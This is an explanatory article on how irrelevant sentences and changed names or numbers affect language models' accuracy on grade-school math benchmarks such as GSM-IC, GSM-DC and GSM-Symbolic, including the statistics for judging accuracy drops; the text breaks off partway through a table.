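# Distractor sensitivity and surface perturbations in language model reasoning

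## What a surface perturbation is and how its effect is measured

A surface perturbation changes the wording, names, numbers, order or format of a problem but not the reasoning needed to solve it. Researchers use these changes to test language models because a model that solves a math or logic problem sometimes fails an altered version that requires the same steps. Some altered versions contain a distractor, a sentence or clause that the correct solution does not use.

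The table shows five versions of one short problem, adapted from a worked example in the prompts that Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) used in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*.

| Version | Problem | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Elsa has 5 apples. Anna has 2 more than Elsa. How many apples do Elsa and Anna have together? | 5 + 2 = 7, then 5 + 7 = 12 |
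| Distractor added | Elsa has 5 apples. Anna has 2 more than Elsa. Liz has 4 peaches. How many apples do Elsa and Anna have together? | 5 + 2 = 7, then 5 + 7 = 12 |
| New names | Tomás has 5 apples. Inês has 2 more than Tomás. How many apples do Tomás and Inês have together? | 5 + 2 = 7, then 5 + 7 = 12 |
| New numbers | Elsa has 8 apples. Anna has 6 more than Elsa. How many apples do Elsa and Anna have together? | 8 + 6 = 14, then 8 + 14 = 22 |
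| Reordered | Anna has 2 more apples than Elsa. Elsa has 5. How many apples do Elsa and Anna have together? | 5 + 2 = 7, then 5 + 7 = 12 |

The problem in every row takes two additions to solve. If the first child has *e* apples and the second has *d* more, the answer is *e* + (*e* + *d*), regardless of the children's names or what Liz owns. The reordered version is slightly harder to follow because the reader cannot turn its first sentence into a number before reading the second.

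An edit's size is a poor guide to whether it changes the problem. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, start from a problem in which Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3, leaving Jack with 8 − 3 = 5. Moving the gift to the start of the text is a surface perturbation because it changes most of the wording but not the equation. Swapping the giver and receiver changes only two words, but it is not a surface perturbation because Jack then has 8 + 3 = 11 pens.

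### The invariance argument

A solver that works from a problem's structure, meaning how its quantities or facts relate to one another, should correctly answer every version. Most experiments in this field therefore rest on the inference that if accuracy falls on the altered versions, the solver must be relying at least partly on something else.

An invariance test changes an input in a way that should leave the output the same, then counts how often the output changes anyway. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) named the test in *Beyond Accuracy*. They took the idea from software engineering, where a "metamorphic" test checks a program by comparing its outputs with each other, so nobody needs to know the correct output beforehand. One commercial program for classifying tweets as positive or negative failed 20.8% of their tests in which only a place name changed.

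Patel and colleagues deleted the question from each math test problem and left only the story. The best model still produced the expected equation for 64.4% of the problems in one standard set and 77.7% in another. A model with no information about word order scored 77.9% on the second set with the questions left in. It had learned to rely on single words. When a problem described 3 letters at every house and 8 houses, it multiplied and got 24. When the problem instead said that John delivered 24 letters in all and asked how many houses he visited, the model relied on "every" again and multiplied 3 by 24. These were small networks trained on a couple of thousand problems at most, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. But the results show that a model can score well on a test while using a very bad method.

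Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, draw a much stronger conclusion about large models. Because scores drop on altered problems, they hypothesize that the models cannot reason logically and instead reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. The drops alone do not establish this. A drop is evidence that something besides a problem's structure affects the answers, but it does not identify what. A steady score would not prove that a model works from structure either, since a shortcut may still work after the particular change the experimenter made.

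Even the modest version of the inference holds only on three conditions, which published experiments meet to very different degrees.

The versions must be equivalent. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the sentences they added did not change the standard solution. Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed ten random variants of each problem and went back to any question that fewer than two models had solved. Ambiguity can still remain after such checks. In the original wording of the apples example, the question is how many apples "they" have together, and once Liz is added, "they" could mean three people. The answer is still 12 because Liz's fruit is peaches. This kind of ambiguity is harder to avoid in distractors written to sound relevant, and it is a central worry about GSM-NoOp, the best-known set of them.

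The versions must also be equally hard to compute, because new numbers can make the arithmetic harder without changing the reasoning. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov had two small models add pairs of numbers and found that accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. The curve they fitted for one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini, gives about a 95% chance of a correct sum for two-digit numbers and 92% for three-digit numbers, before any penalty for carrying. If errors are independent, the model would get all three sums in a three-sum problem right about 85% of the time with the shorter numbers and 77% with the longer ones. That eight-point drop would occur with no change in the model's grasp of the problem. This is a concern for GSM-Symbolic, because Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in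 *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found larger numbers in its variants than in the originals. They also found significant changes in only 8 of the 20 models they re-tested.

Finally, the drop must be larger than chance would produce, and with the usual test sizes that is a surprisingly demanding condition.

### Three measures and their error bars

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 original problems and 81 of 100 variants, one variant for each original. Write $A_0 = 0.90$ for the first accuracy and $A_1 = 0.81$ for the second. Three measures are in common use:

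$$\text{accuracy drop} = A_0 - A_1 = 9 \text{ percentage points}$$

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0} = \frac{9}{90} = 10\%$$

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - A_1}{1 - A_0} = \frac{19}{10} = 1.9$$

*GSM-Plus* (2024), a collection of altered grade-school problems, calls the relative drop the "performance drop rate". Shi and colleagues report "normalized accuracy", $A_1/A_0$, which is one minus the relative drop and equals 0.9 here.

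Which model looks fragile can depend on the measure used. *GSM-Plus* reports the accuracies and relative drops below, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Accuracy drop (points) | Relative drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.25% | 85.58% | 7.7 | 8.2% | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.62% | 61.19% | 12.4 | 16.9% | 1.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.58% | 26.18% | 13.4 | 33.9% | 1.2 |
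| LLaMA-2-7B | 13.42% | 8.12% | 5.3 | 39.5% | 1.1 |

Mistral-7B loses the most points. LLaMA-2-7B loses the fewest points but the largest share of its original score. GPT-4 has the worst error ratio of the four models, even though it is easily the best solver in the table.

GPT-4 scores badly on the error ratio because the ratio divides by the baseline error, which is small for a strong model. A model that drops from 99 correct answers out of 100 to 97 has tripled its errors, while one that drops from 50 to 48 has an error ratio of only 1.04. The tripling matters to someone who uses a system because it is almost never wrong. But when the baseline error is this small, a single problem can change the ratio a lot. If the first model had missed two original problems instead of one, its ratio would have been 1.5. An error ratio is therefore nearly impossible to interpret unless the baseline error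 is reported with it.

How much of the nine-point drop could be luck? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool, is then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

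and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For 90 correct out of 100 the standard error is 3 points, so the interval runs from about 84% to 96%. Even that is slightly too confident. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 83% to 94%.

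The difference between two scores is noisier than either score. For two independent sets of questions the squared standard errors add:

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{0.030^2 + 0.039^2} \approx 0.049$$

The 95% interval for the drop from 90% to 81% is therefore 9 ± 9.7 points, which includes zero, so the result is compatible with no effect. With 1,319 questions in each set, the same two percentages would give an interval of 9 ± 2.7 points.

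Comparing each variant with its matching original, as Miller recommends, can narrow the interval without adding questions. Suppose the model solved 11 originals whose variants it failed, and failed 2 originals whose variants it solved. The net loss is 9, and the paired interval is 9 ± 6.9, which excludes zero. If the counts were 17 and 8, the net loss would be the same, but the interval would be back to 9 ± 9.7, which includes zero. A reader who has only the totals of 90 and 81 cannot tell these cases apart. Models can also give different answers to the same question on different runs, and averaging over several runs removes some of that noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled comparisons can detect differences several times smaller this way. Averaging does not make 50 variants of one problem equivalent to 50 independent problems, so tests built from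 templates (problems with slots for names and numbers) need a statistical model that accounts for the dependence between variants.

### GSM8K, chain of thought and reasoning-trained models

Most of the altered problems in this literature are based on GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, paid people to write the problems and reserved 1,319 of them for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. The designers tried to avoid problems that differed only in superficial details, but later researchers created such variants to test models. Two features of the set complicate these tests. First, because it has been public for years, a model may have seen the original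 problems and answers during training, which would raise its accuracy on the originals and produce a drop on any new variant. Second, the set has become easy for models, with GPT-4o solving 95.2% of the test problems in Mirzadeh and colleagues' 2024 runs. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that up to 2% of their problems contain errors serious enough to invalidate them. The baseline error rate is therefore small and partly due to faulty problems, which makes it a poor denominator for calculating relative changes in error.

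A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. For Elsa and Anna, it might work out Anna's 7 apples, then add them to Elsa's 5 to get 12. Experimenters usually obtain one by placing a few solved examples before the problem or by adding an instruction to think step by step. The steps greatly affect performance. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to give its final answer directly, accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The steps also often show where an irrelevant number entered the calculation, which is useful for studying distractors. Accuracies on perturbed problems are hard to compare unless the models had the same opportunity to write steps.

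A reasoning-trained model has been trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to answer with a long chain of thought by default. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones, such as those that ended in a correct answer. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first such model in wide use. The extra length could help a model notice that Liz's peaches are irrelevant, but it could also lead the model to find a use for them. Mirzadeh and colleagues ran their other models with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next word, so that one prompt should produce one answer. OpenAI's interface did not allow this setting for o1-preview or the smaller o1-mini, and their answers to the same prompt varied between runs. On the 100 original problems, o1-preview made four mistakes.

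## Adding irrelevant sentences: GSM-IC and GSM-DC

In the simplest distractor test, researchers add one irrelevant sentence to a problem that a model can solve and give it to the model again. Shi and colleagues ran the first systematic version of this test on large language models, using a set they named GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context). They drew 1,000 problems at random from the GSM8K training set and kept 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Sixty of these problems take two steps to solve, and the rest take three to seven.

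### How the distractors in GSM-IC vary

In one of the 100 problems, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, so she needs 13 − 5 = 8 more. The distractor always goes just before the question. It varies in topic, person and number:

- The topic either fits the story or does not. A sentence about riding 8 kilometers to the bus station counts as on topic, and one about somebody's shoe size as off topic.
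- The person is either connected to someone in the story, such as Jeanne's father or neighbor, or a stranger such as Ada or Jack.
- The number is either in range or out of range. It is in range if it is within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution.

For each problem, the researchers prepared eight sentence templates, ten names and eight numbers. Combining these in every possible way would give 640 versions of a problem. The finished set has 58,052 versions, and to save money the researchers tested a random 4,000 of them, or about 40 per problem.

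When a distractor made a question ambiguous, the researchers reworded the question, for example by replacing "she" with a name. They also avoided sentences that might change how much money a family shares. They were less strict about whether the stories made sense. In one problem, Jessica is 24, Claire is 18, and the distractor says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. He would have been 12 then, and 14 when Claire was born. This doesn't change Jessica's age, but it might make a careful reader pause.

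The percentages below describe early models from 2022. Most come from OpenAI's code-davinci-002, and some from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Other researchers have since tested o1-preview and later models with irrelevant context.

Shi and colleagues compared four ways of prompting. Their chain-of-thought prompt contains a single worked example, the apples problem with Elsa and Anna. Least-to-most prompting uses the same example, but its solution breaks the question into smaller ones and answers them in order. In program prompting, the model writes a short Python program, which a computer then runs. Zero-shot chain of thought uses only the instruction to think step by step.

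### What one sentence did to accuracy

These are the results for code-davinci-002:

| Prompting method | Original problems | Distracted versions | Problems with every version solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95% | 72.4% | 6% |
| Least-to-most | 94% | 77.5% | 18% |
| Program | 83% | 54.4% | 5% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 44% | 29.0% | 1% |

The newer text-davinci-003 had lower initial accuracy, but its accuracy dropped less. It fell from 80% to 68.4% with chain-of-thought prompting and from 81% to 76.3% with least-to-most prompting.

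The last column holds a stricter measure, macro accuracy, which gives credit for a problem only if the model solves all of its distracted versions:

$$\text{macro accuracy} = \frac{\text{base problems with every version solved}}{\text{all base problems}}$$

No method got above 18% macro accuracy without extra help, but this number depends heavily on how many versions each problem has. A model that failed one version in a hundred at random would solve all 40 versions of a problem with probability $0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$, so its macro accuracy would be only 67%. The original problems were a much easier test because the model had to solve each of them only once. Shi and colleagues did not test 40 harmless rewordings of each original, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 94% and 18% comes from irrelevant information and how much from having 40 chances to fail.

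The errors in GSM-IC do not look random, however. Least-to-most prompting solved every version of 18 problems, whereas almost no problem would have a perfect record if each version had an independent 77.5% chance of success ($0.775^{40} \approx 0.00004$). Some problems evidently remain solvable with almost any distractor, so the errors are concentrated in the others.

The way the researchers chose the problems may also inflate the drop. Chain-of-thought prompting solved 95% of the selected problems but only 60.3% of a broader GSM8K development set. When researchers keep the problems that a model has solved, they also keep some that it solved by luck, and a lucky answer may disappear after any change to the text. This matters less for comparisons between types of distractor, because every type was added to the same 100 problems. Those comparisons are the more trustworthy part of the experiment.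 Here they are for code-davinci-002, as percentages of distracted versions solved:

| Prompting method | On topic | Off topic | Connected person | Stranger | In-range number | Out-of-range number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 63.1 | 80.7 | 68.3 | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.6 |
| Least-to-most | 70.8 | 83.4 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 77.8 |
| Program | 44.1 | 63.5 | 50.7 | 58.4 | 54.3 | 54.5 |

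The topic of the added sentence matters most, with an accuracy gap of 13 to 19 points between on-topic and off-topic sentences. Mentioning a person connected to someone in the problem lowers accuracy by about 8 points under two of the prompting methods, but barely changes it under least-to-most prompting. Surprisingly, the size of the number in the added sentence hardly matters. A person would notice that a shoe size of 5,000 is implausible, but such clues helped these models little.

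The written steps show two kinds of error, one of which is using the irrelevant number in the calculation. In one problem, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, which leaves $76. When the problem also mentioned that her mother's monthly rent is $10, all three methods with a worked example subtracted the rent and answered $66.

A distractor can cause an error even when the model doesn't use its number. In one problem, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that each last two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The distractor says that her neighbor buys shampoo every 10 months. With least-to-most prompting, the model used the 10 and answered $960. With chain-of-thought prompting, it left out the 10 but also left out the fact that a bar lasts two months, and answered $96. Counting how often irrelevant numbers appear in a model's working would therefore underestimate the harm distractors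 cause.

### Remedies without training

Shi and colleagues tried three remedies: adding an instruction to the prompt, putting a distractor into the worked example, and taking a majority vote over several answers. The table gives the percentage of distracted versions that code-davinci-002 solved, with macro accuracy in brackets.

| Prompting method | No remedy | Instruction | Distractor in the example | Majority vote |
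|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 72.4 (6) | 77.8 (15) | 76.8 (14) | 88.1 (30) |
| Least-to-most | 77.5 (18) | 80.6 (25) | 80.7 (28) | 93.4 (45) |
| Program | 54.4 (5) | 56.7 (6) | 62.2 (9) | 74.6 (13) |

The instruction was "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." It adds only one sentence to the prompt and did not lower accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems. On questions about football reports, which naturally contain many irrelevant facts, it raised chain-of-thought accuracy slightly, from 67.4% to 68.9%.

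The instruction does not always help. In *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) gave a similar instruction to LLaMA-2-70B-chat and saw no consistent improvement on GSM-IC, possibly because they used no worked examples. Shi and colleagues also tested the instruction without worked examples, and it raised accuracy by only 1.5 points.

For the worked example, Shi and colleagues added Liz's 4 peaches to the apples problem and left its solution unchanged, so the model saw a solution that didn't use the distractor. A prompt with four examples scored higher than the single example on ordinary GSM8K problems (66.3% to 60.3%), but slightly lower on problems with distractors that took more than two steps (69.4% to 70.8%). With the instruction added, it scored more than 5 points lower on those longer problems. The four examples contained no distractors,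 and the researchers suspect that the model overfit to them.

The location of the irrelevant material within the example also matters. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* tested examples whose worked solutions contained irrelevant thoughts, and a base model's accuracy fell by 1.4% to 19.8%. An example apparently helps when its solution shows how to ignore irrelevant material, but hurts when the solution includes such material.

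Majority voting (self-consistency) gave the largest gains. The model solved each problem 20 times with some randomness, and the most common answer was taken as final. For 99.7% of the distracted versions, at least one of the 20 chain-of-thought or least-to-most solutions was correct, so the model could solve nearly all of these problems, but not reliably. A user who does not know the answer cannot tell which solutions are correct, and the best macro accuracy after voting was only 45%. Voting also helps on clean problems, so some of its benefit is unrelated to distractors. In the zero-shot condition, it raised accuracy from 29.0% to 64.3% on the distracted versions and from 44% to 76% on the originals.

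Weston and Sukhbaatar took a more direct approach. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, gives some weight to nearly everything in its prompt, including text that it should ignore. Their method, System 2 Attention, therefore removes the text before the model tries to solve anything. It has two steps:

1. The model receives the problem with a request to extract the related and useful part, along with the question.
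2. The model receives only this rewritten version and solves it.

In one example, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, and Mary has three times as many plus 10 more, so Mary has 25. The distractor is that Max has 1000 more books than Mary. LLaMA-2-70B-chat used the 1000 in an equation and answered 328. When it rewrote the problem first, it dropped the sentence about Max and got 25. Across GSM-IC, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% for on-topic distractors and by about 12 points for randomly chosen ones.

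Removing the original text seems to be important. On trivia questions that came with a user's correct or mistaken guess, replacing the prompt with a rewritten version raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%, while keeping both versions raised it only to 74.5%. However, the model can't use any information it wrongly deleted, and the user pays for the extra text.

Rewriting can only work if the model can tell which sentence is irrelevant. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models* that prominent models could identify irrelevant information in GSMIR, another set of primary-school problems with distractors. Yet rewriting's score of 61.3% is low for problems picked for being easy. Rewriting could probably do better, since Weston and Sukhbaatar made little effort to optimize their prompts.

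### Building distractors into a graph: GSM-DC

GSM-IC adds a single sentence to mostly short problems, so it cannot measure the effect of adding more irrelevant facts or lengthening the solution. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC (Grade School Math with Distracting Context) to control both. A program generates each problem as a graph, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the second depends on the first.

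The program works in four stages:

1. It generates a graph without loops, so that no quantity depends on itself.
2. It puts the quantities in an order in which each can be calculated from earlier ones, and picks out the chain that leads to the answer. This chain is the solution path, and its length is the number of reasoning steps.
3. It takes quantities that are not on the path and attaches a chosen number of them as distractors. Some get a fixed value. Others depend on quantities in the solution.
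4. It turns every quantity and arrow into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

One of the published examples has three quantities on the solution path and two distractors. The letters are added here for convenience.

| Quantity | What the problem states | Role |
|---|---|---|
| A: T&T Supermarkets at the Arts Campus | equals 3 | solution path |
| B: Zion Markets at the Science Park | 1 more than A | solution path |
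| C: Meat Markets at the Arts Campus | 4 times B | solution path, and the quantity asked for |
| D: Seafood Supermarkets at the Arts Campus | A + B + C | distractor |
| E: T&T Supermarkets at the Engineering Campus | equals 4 | distractor |

The solution is A = 3, B = 4 and C = 16. To keep numbers small, GSM-DC uses only the remainder after division by 5 (modulo 5), so the answer is 1. Arrows can run from the solution path to a distractor but never back. For example, D depends on C, but C does not depend on D, so removing D does not change C. This rule guarantees that distractors leave the answer unchanged, so nobody has to check thousands of problems by hand.

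Because the program knows the solution path, it can also grade the written steps. Yang and colleagues report three scores:

- Answer accuracy requires only the right final number.
- Path accuracy requires the solution to include every quantity it needs and no others, even if the arithmetic is wrong.
- Step accuracy requires the right path and correct arithmetic throughout.

In one problem, GPT-4o-mini chose all the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 as 0. In arithmetic modulo 5 the result is 4, because −1 wraps around to 4. The solution passed on path accuracy but failed on step and answer accuracy. Conversely, a solver who calculates D and then ignores it can give the right answer and still fail on path and step accuracy, though most teachers would not mark the extra calculation as a mistake. Answer accuracy is too generous, since a blind guess among the five possible answers is right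 20% of the time.

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five steps and 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. They gave the models five worked examples and some background on how the quantities were related. On five-step problems, the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Both drops are 24 points, which is well beyond chance for samples of this size. Answer accuracy also fell but remained relatively high.

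Even with a single distractor, the scores are very low for five steps of school arithmetic, given that GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-4.1, solves about 95% of GSM8K. The odd modular arithmetic, stilted sentences and strict grading must account for many of the errors. The decline from 1 to 15 distractors is better evidence of distraction than the low scores, although 15 distractors also make a problem much longer.

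Yang and colleagues summarize the decline with a power law. If $E$ is the error rate and $m$ the number of distractors, then roughly

$$E \propto m^{\delta}$$

where a larger $\delta$ means that errors grow faster. For Grok-3-Beta they give a $\delta$ of about 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five, and they conclude that distractors do more harm in longer problems. The curves they plot do get steeper with depth, but the value of 0.49 cannot be right for step accuracy. Starting from an error rate of 57% with one distractor, it would predict an error rate above 100% by the fourth. The measured rise from 57% to 81% over fifteen distractors corresponds to a $\delta$ of only about 0.13.

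### Training on distractors

Yang and colleagues also trained LLaMA-3.2-1B, a very small model with about one billion parameters, to handle distractors, using 30,000 GSM-DC problems of up to 15 steps. They trained one version on only clean problems and others on problems with light, medium or hard distraction, or a mixture. They then tested the versions on new problems of up to 15 steps, the same range as in training (in distribution), and on problems of 16 to 22 steps (out of distribution). The table gives step accuracy in percent.

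| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, distractors in test | 16–22 steps, distractors in test | Up to 15 steps, clean test | 16–22 steps, clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 13.2 | 82.0 | 17.1 |
| Light | 64.8 | 6.9 | 67.3 | 7.1 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 7.2 | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Hard | 78.0 | 18.6 | 82.3 | 19.9 |
| Mixed | 73.2 | 15.3 | 78.1 | 15.6 |

Within the training range, training on hard distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems with distractors and did not lower it on clean ones. On this narrow kind of problem, the trained model did almost as well with distractors as without them.

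Beyond 15 steps, the benefit nearly disappears. The model trained on hard distractors scored 18.6%, against 13.2% for the model trained on clean problems. This 5-point gap is weak evidence of a benefit, because two models with similar training sets differed by 10 points. The light level contains no distractors in problems of 11 or more steps, so the longest training problems were equally clean for the first two models in the table, yet they scored 17.1% and 7.1% on clean problems of 16 to 22 steps.

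Adding a search improved the results further. A second model, a process reward model, scored unfinished solutions, and the first model continued only the most promising ones. The reward model was trained on solutions in which a parser had marked the first mistake and everything after it as wrong. With the search, the model trained on hard distractors improved from 18.6% to 24.2% on the longer problems but only from 78.0% to 79.5% on the shorter ones. All of these tests use the same templates as the training problems, so they do not show whether the training would help with distractors in ordinary prose.

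In *Cutting Through the Noise*, Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained larger models on more natural text. Their dataset, PROBLEMATHIC, has about 1,900 training problems and a small test set, split into problems that need one operation and those that need more. The distractors are numbers that the solution doesn't use. For example, a question about how many rulers are in a drawer also mentions that the drawer is 80 percent full. In the training problems, the added number could not have the same unit as any number in the original. The researchers wrote the test distractors by hand and allowed trickier ones, such as the amount of brown sugar used for cookies in a question about the brown sugar in brownies.

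Before any training, nine large models lost about 26% of their accuracy on average on the distracted problems. The relative drop ranged from 16% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 42% for Qwen-1.5 with 72 billion parameters. These drops may be partly an artifact of the test sets. In the one-operation set, most published scores equal a whole number of correct answers out of 80 for the original problems and out of 61 for the distracted ones, so the two sets of problems apparently do not correspond one-to-one.

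The drops were much smaller on GSM-8K-Adv, a distracted version of GSM8K that the same researchers generated by prompting a language model. Without worked examples, five models lost between 2.4 and 5.7 points. Mistral Large fell from 71.4% to 65.6%, but scored 70.1% on a version of GSM8K in which only the numbers had changed. The researchers also checked 310 of their generated problems by hand and found that the distractor had changed the correct answer in 6% of them. If GSM-8K-Adv has the same share of faulty problems, they alone would account for about 4 of the nearly 6 points Mistral Large lost.

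Training on problems with distractors usually helped. The table shows percent accuracy on test problems with distractors, after training on problems with or without them.

| Model | One operation, clean training | One operation, distracted training | Several operations, clean training | Several operations, distracted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B) | 42.6 | 50.8 | 22.0 | 28.4 |
| Mistral (7B) | 36.1 | 50.8 | 22.9 | 27.6 |
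| Llama-2 (13B) | 62.3 | 60.7 | 19.3 | 29.4 |

The average gain is about 7 points in both halves of the test. That is far less than the 42 points in GSM-DC, but these models were trained on fewer than 2,000 examples instead of 30,000, and the test distractors differed more from those in training. The test sets are too small for any single row of the table to be reliable. The researchers repeated the experiment with MultiArith, an older set of word problems, and all three models again did better on problems with distractors after training with distractors. But the 13B model's score on clean problems fell from 36.8% to 32.2%.

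A model might also learn to recognize a certain style of distractor without learning to judge relevance. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, object that the distractors in GSM-IC and GSM-8K-Adv are too easy to spot. In one GSM-8K-Adv problem about cats in a pet store, the distractor is the humidity, which a model could learn to skip by topic alone. Their own distractors are closely related to the rest of the problem. In one example, Albert buys large pizzas with 16 slices and small ones with 8, and the distractor is that a medium pizza has 12. Such distractors are similar to NoOp clauses, which seem to bear on the calculation but should not change it.

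They report that Llama2-7B's accuracy fell from 62.0% on GSM8K to 40.2% with these distractors, compared with 56.3% on GSM-8K-Adv. The objection is reasonable, but the numbers deserve little weight. GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote the distractors and checked that they left the answer unchanged. The 62.0% score is also strange, since *GSM-Plus* reports 13.4% on GSM8K for a model of the same name.

### Messy input from users

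Real users make typos, ramble and leave things half explained, and they rarely add just one grammatical distractor. *ArithmAttack* (2025) tests a crude version of this noise by inserting punctuation marks at random positions in GSM8K problems, in amounts equal to 10%, 30% or 50% of the length of the text. All eight open models did worse. The strongest, Llama 3.1, fell from 82.3% to 77.0% at the highest noise level, while Gemma 2 fell from 49.7% to 35.6%. Because the marks carry no information that could compete with the problem, some of the loss on distractor tests may come from clutter of any kind rather than from a failure to judge relevance.

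*GSM-Noise* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) systematically alters grade-school math problems to resemble real users' input. The noise reduced the accuracy of open models such as LLaMA and Qwen. Closed models lost less accuracy.

Their remedy follows the same idea as System 2 Attention. Before reasoning, the model refines the input by filtering out irrelevant details and restructuring the key points. Prompting a model to do this improved performance by 2–12%, training it on examples of refined input by 4–13%, and reinforcement learning by 3–25%. The low ends of these ranges mean that gains were very small for some models or conditions, even with the most effective method.

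## Changing names and numbers: GSM-Symbolic and its re-analysis

Adding a sentence to a problem makes it longer, so a model may fail because of the extra text alone. Changing the names and numbers avoids this because the length and solution steps stay the same. GSM-Symbolic, the best-known test of this kind, uses 100 questions from the GSM8K test set. Mirzadeh and colleagues released it in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

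### From a question to a template

In one of the 100 questions, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The tube must have held 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the names and numbers with slots and gave each slot a set of permitted values. The last column shows one of the resulting variants.

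| Slot | Original | Permitted values | A variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Sophie | a list of names | Valeria |
| Relative | nephew | nephew, cousin or brother | nephew |
| Blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 | 71 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 | 47 |
| Rings | 9 | 5 to 100 | 30 |
| Total | 62 | 100 to 500 | 238 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 | 90 |

A program fills the slots at random and keeps only combinations that make sense; here, the four kinds of toys must add up to the total. Each template produced 50 variants, for 5,000 problems in all. The researchers arranged them in 50 sets of 100, each with one variant of every question. A model therefore gets 50 scores on the variants and one on the 100 originals.

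Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov pointed out in ICLR Blogposts that the original total, 62, and answer, 14, both lie outside this template's permitted values. The template therefore can't produce the question it came from, and its variants nearly always have larger numbers.

### Scores on the variants

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four OpenAI models, all with eight worked examples in the prompt. The table shows six of these models. "Spread" is the standard deviation of a model's scores on the 50 sets. The last column gives the spread expected if each answer were independently correct with probability *p*, the model's average accuracy, which is $\sqrt{100\,p(1-p)}$.

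| Model | Originals (%) | Variants, average (%) | Spread (points) | Spread from chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Mathstral-7b | 80 | 74.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it interesting that scores varied at all, since the sets differ only in names and values. They also pointed out that for 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was at the high end of the range for the variants.

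GSM-Symbolic then changed names and numbers separately. With new names only, average accuracy stayed close to accuracy on the original questions. It fell further with new numbers, and further still with both, and the spread of scores grew in the same order. The paper calls even the variation from names alone "striking and concerning", because it would not be expected from a grade-school student who understood the math.

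GSM-Symbolic also includes harder versions with one or two extra clauses, called GSM-P1 and GSM-P2, and an easier version with one fewer clause. The extra clauses require extra steps, so these are not surface perturbations. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 after that, so a 60-minute call costs $6 + $25 = $31. The P1 version cuts the price further, to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The P2 version also takes 25% off any bill over $10, which brings the cost down to $18.

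| Model | One clause fewer | GSM-Symbolic | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 84.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 |
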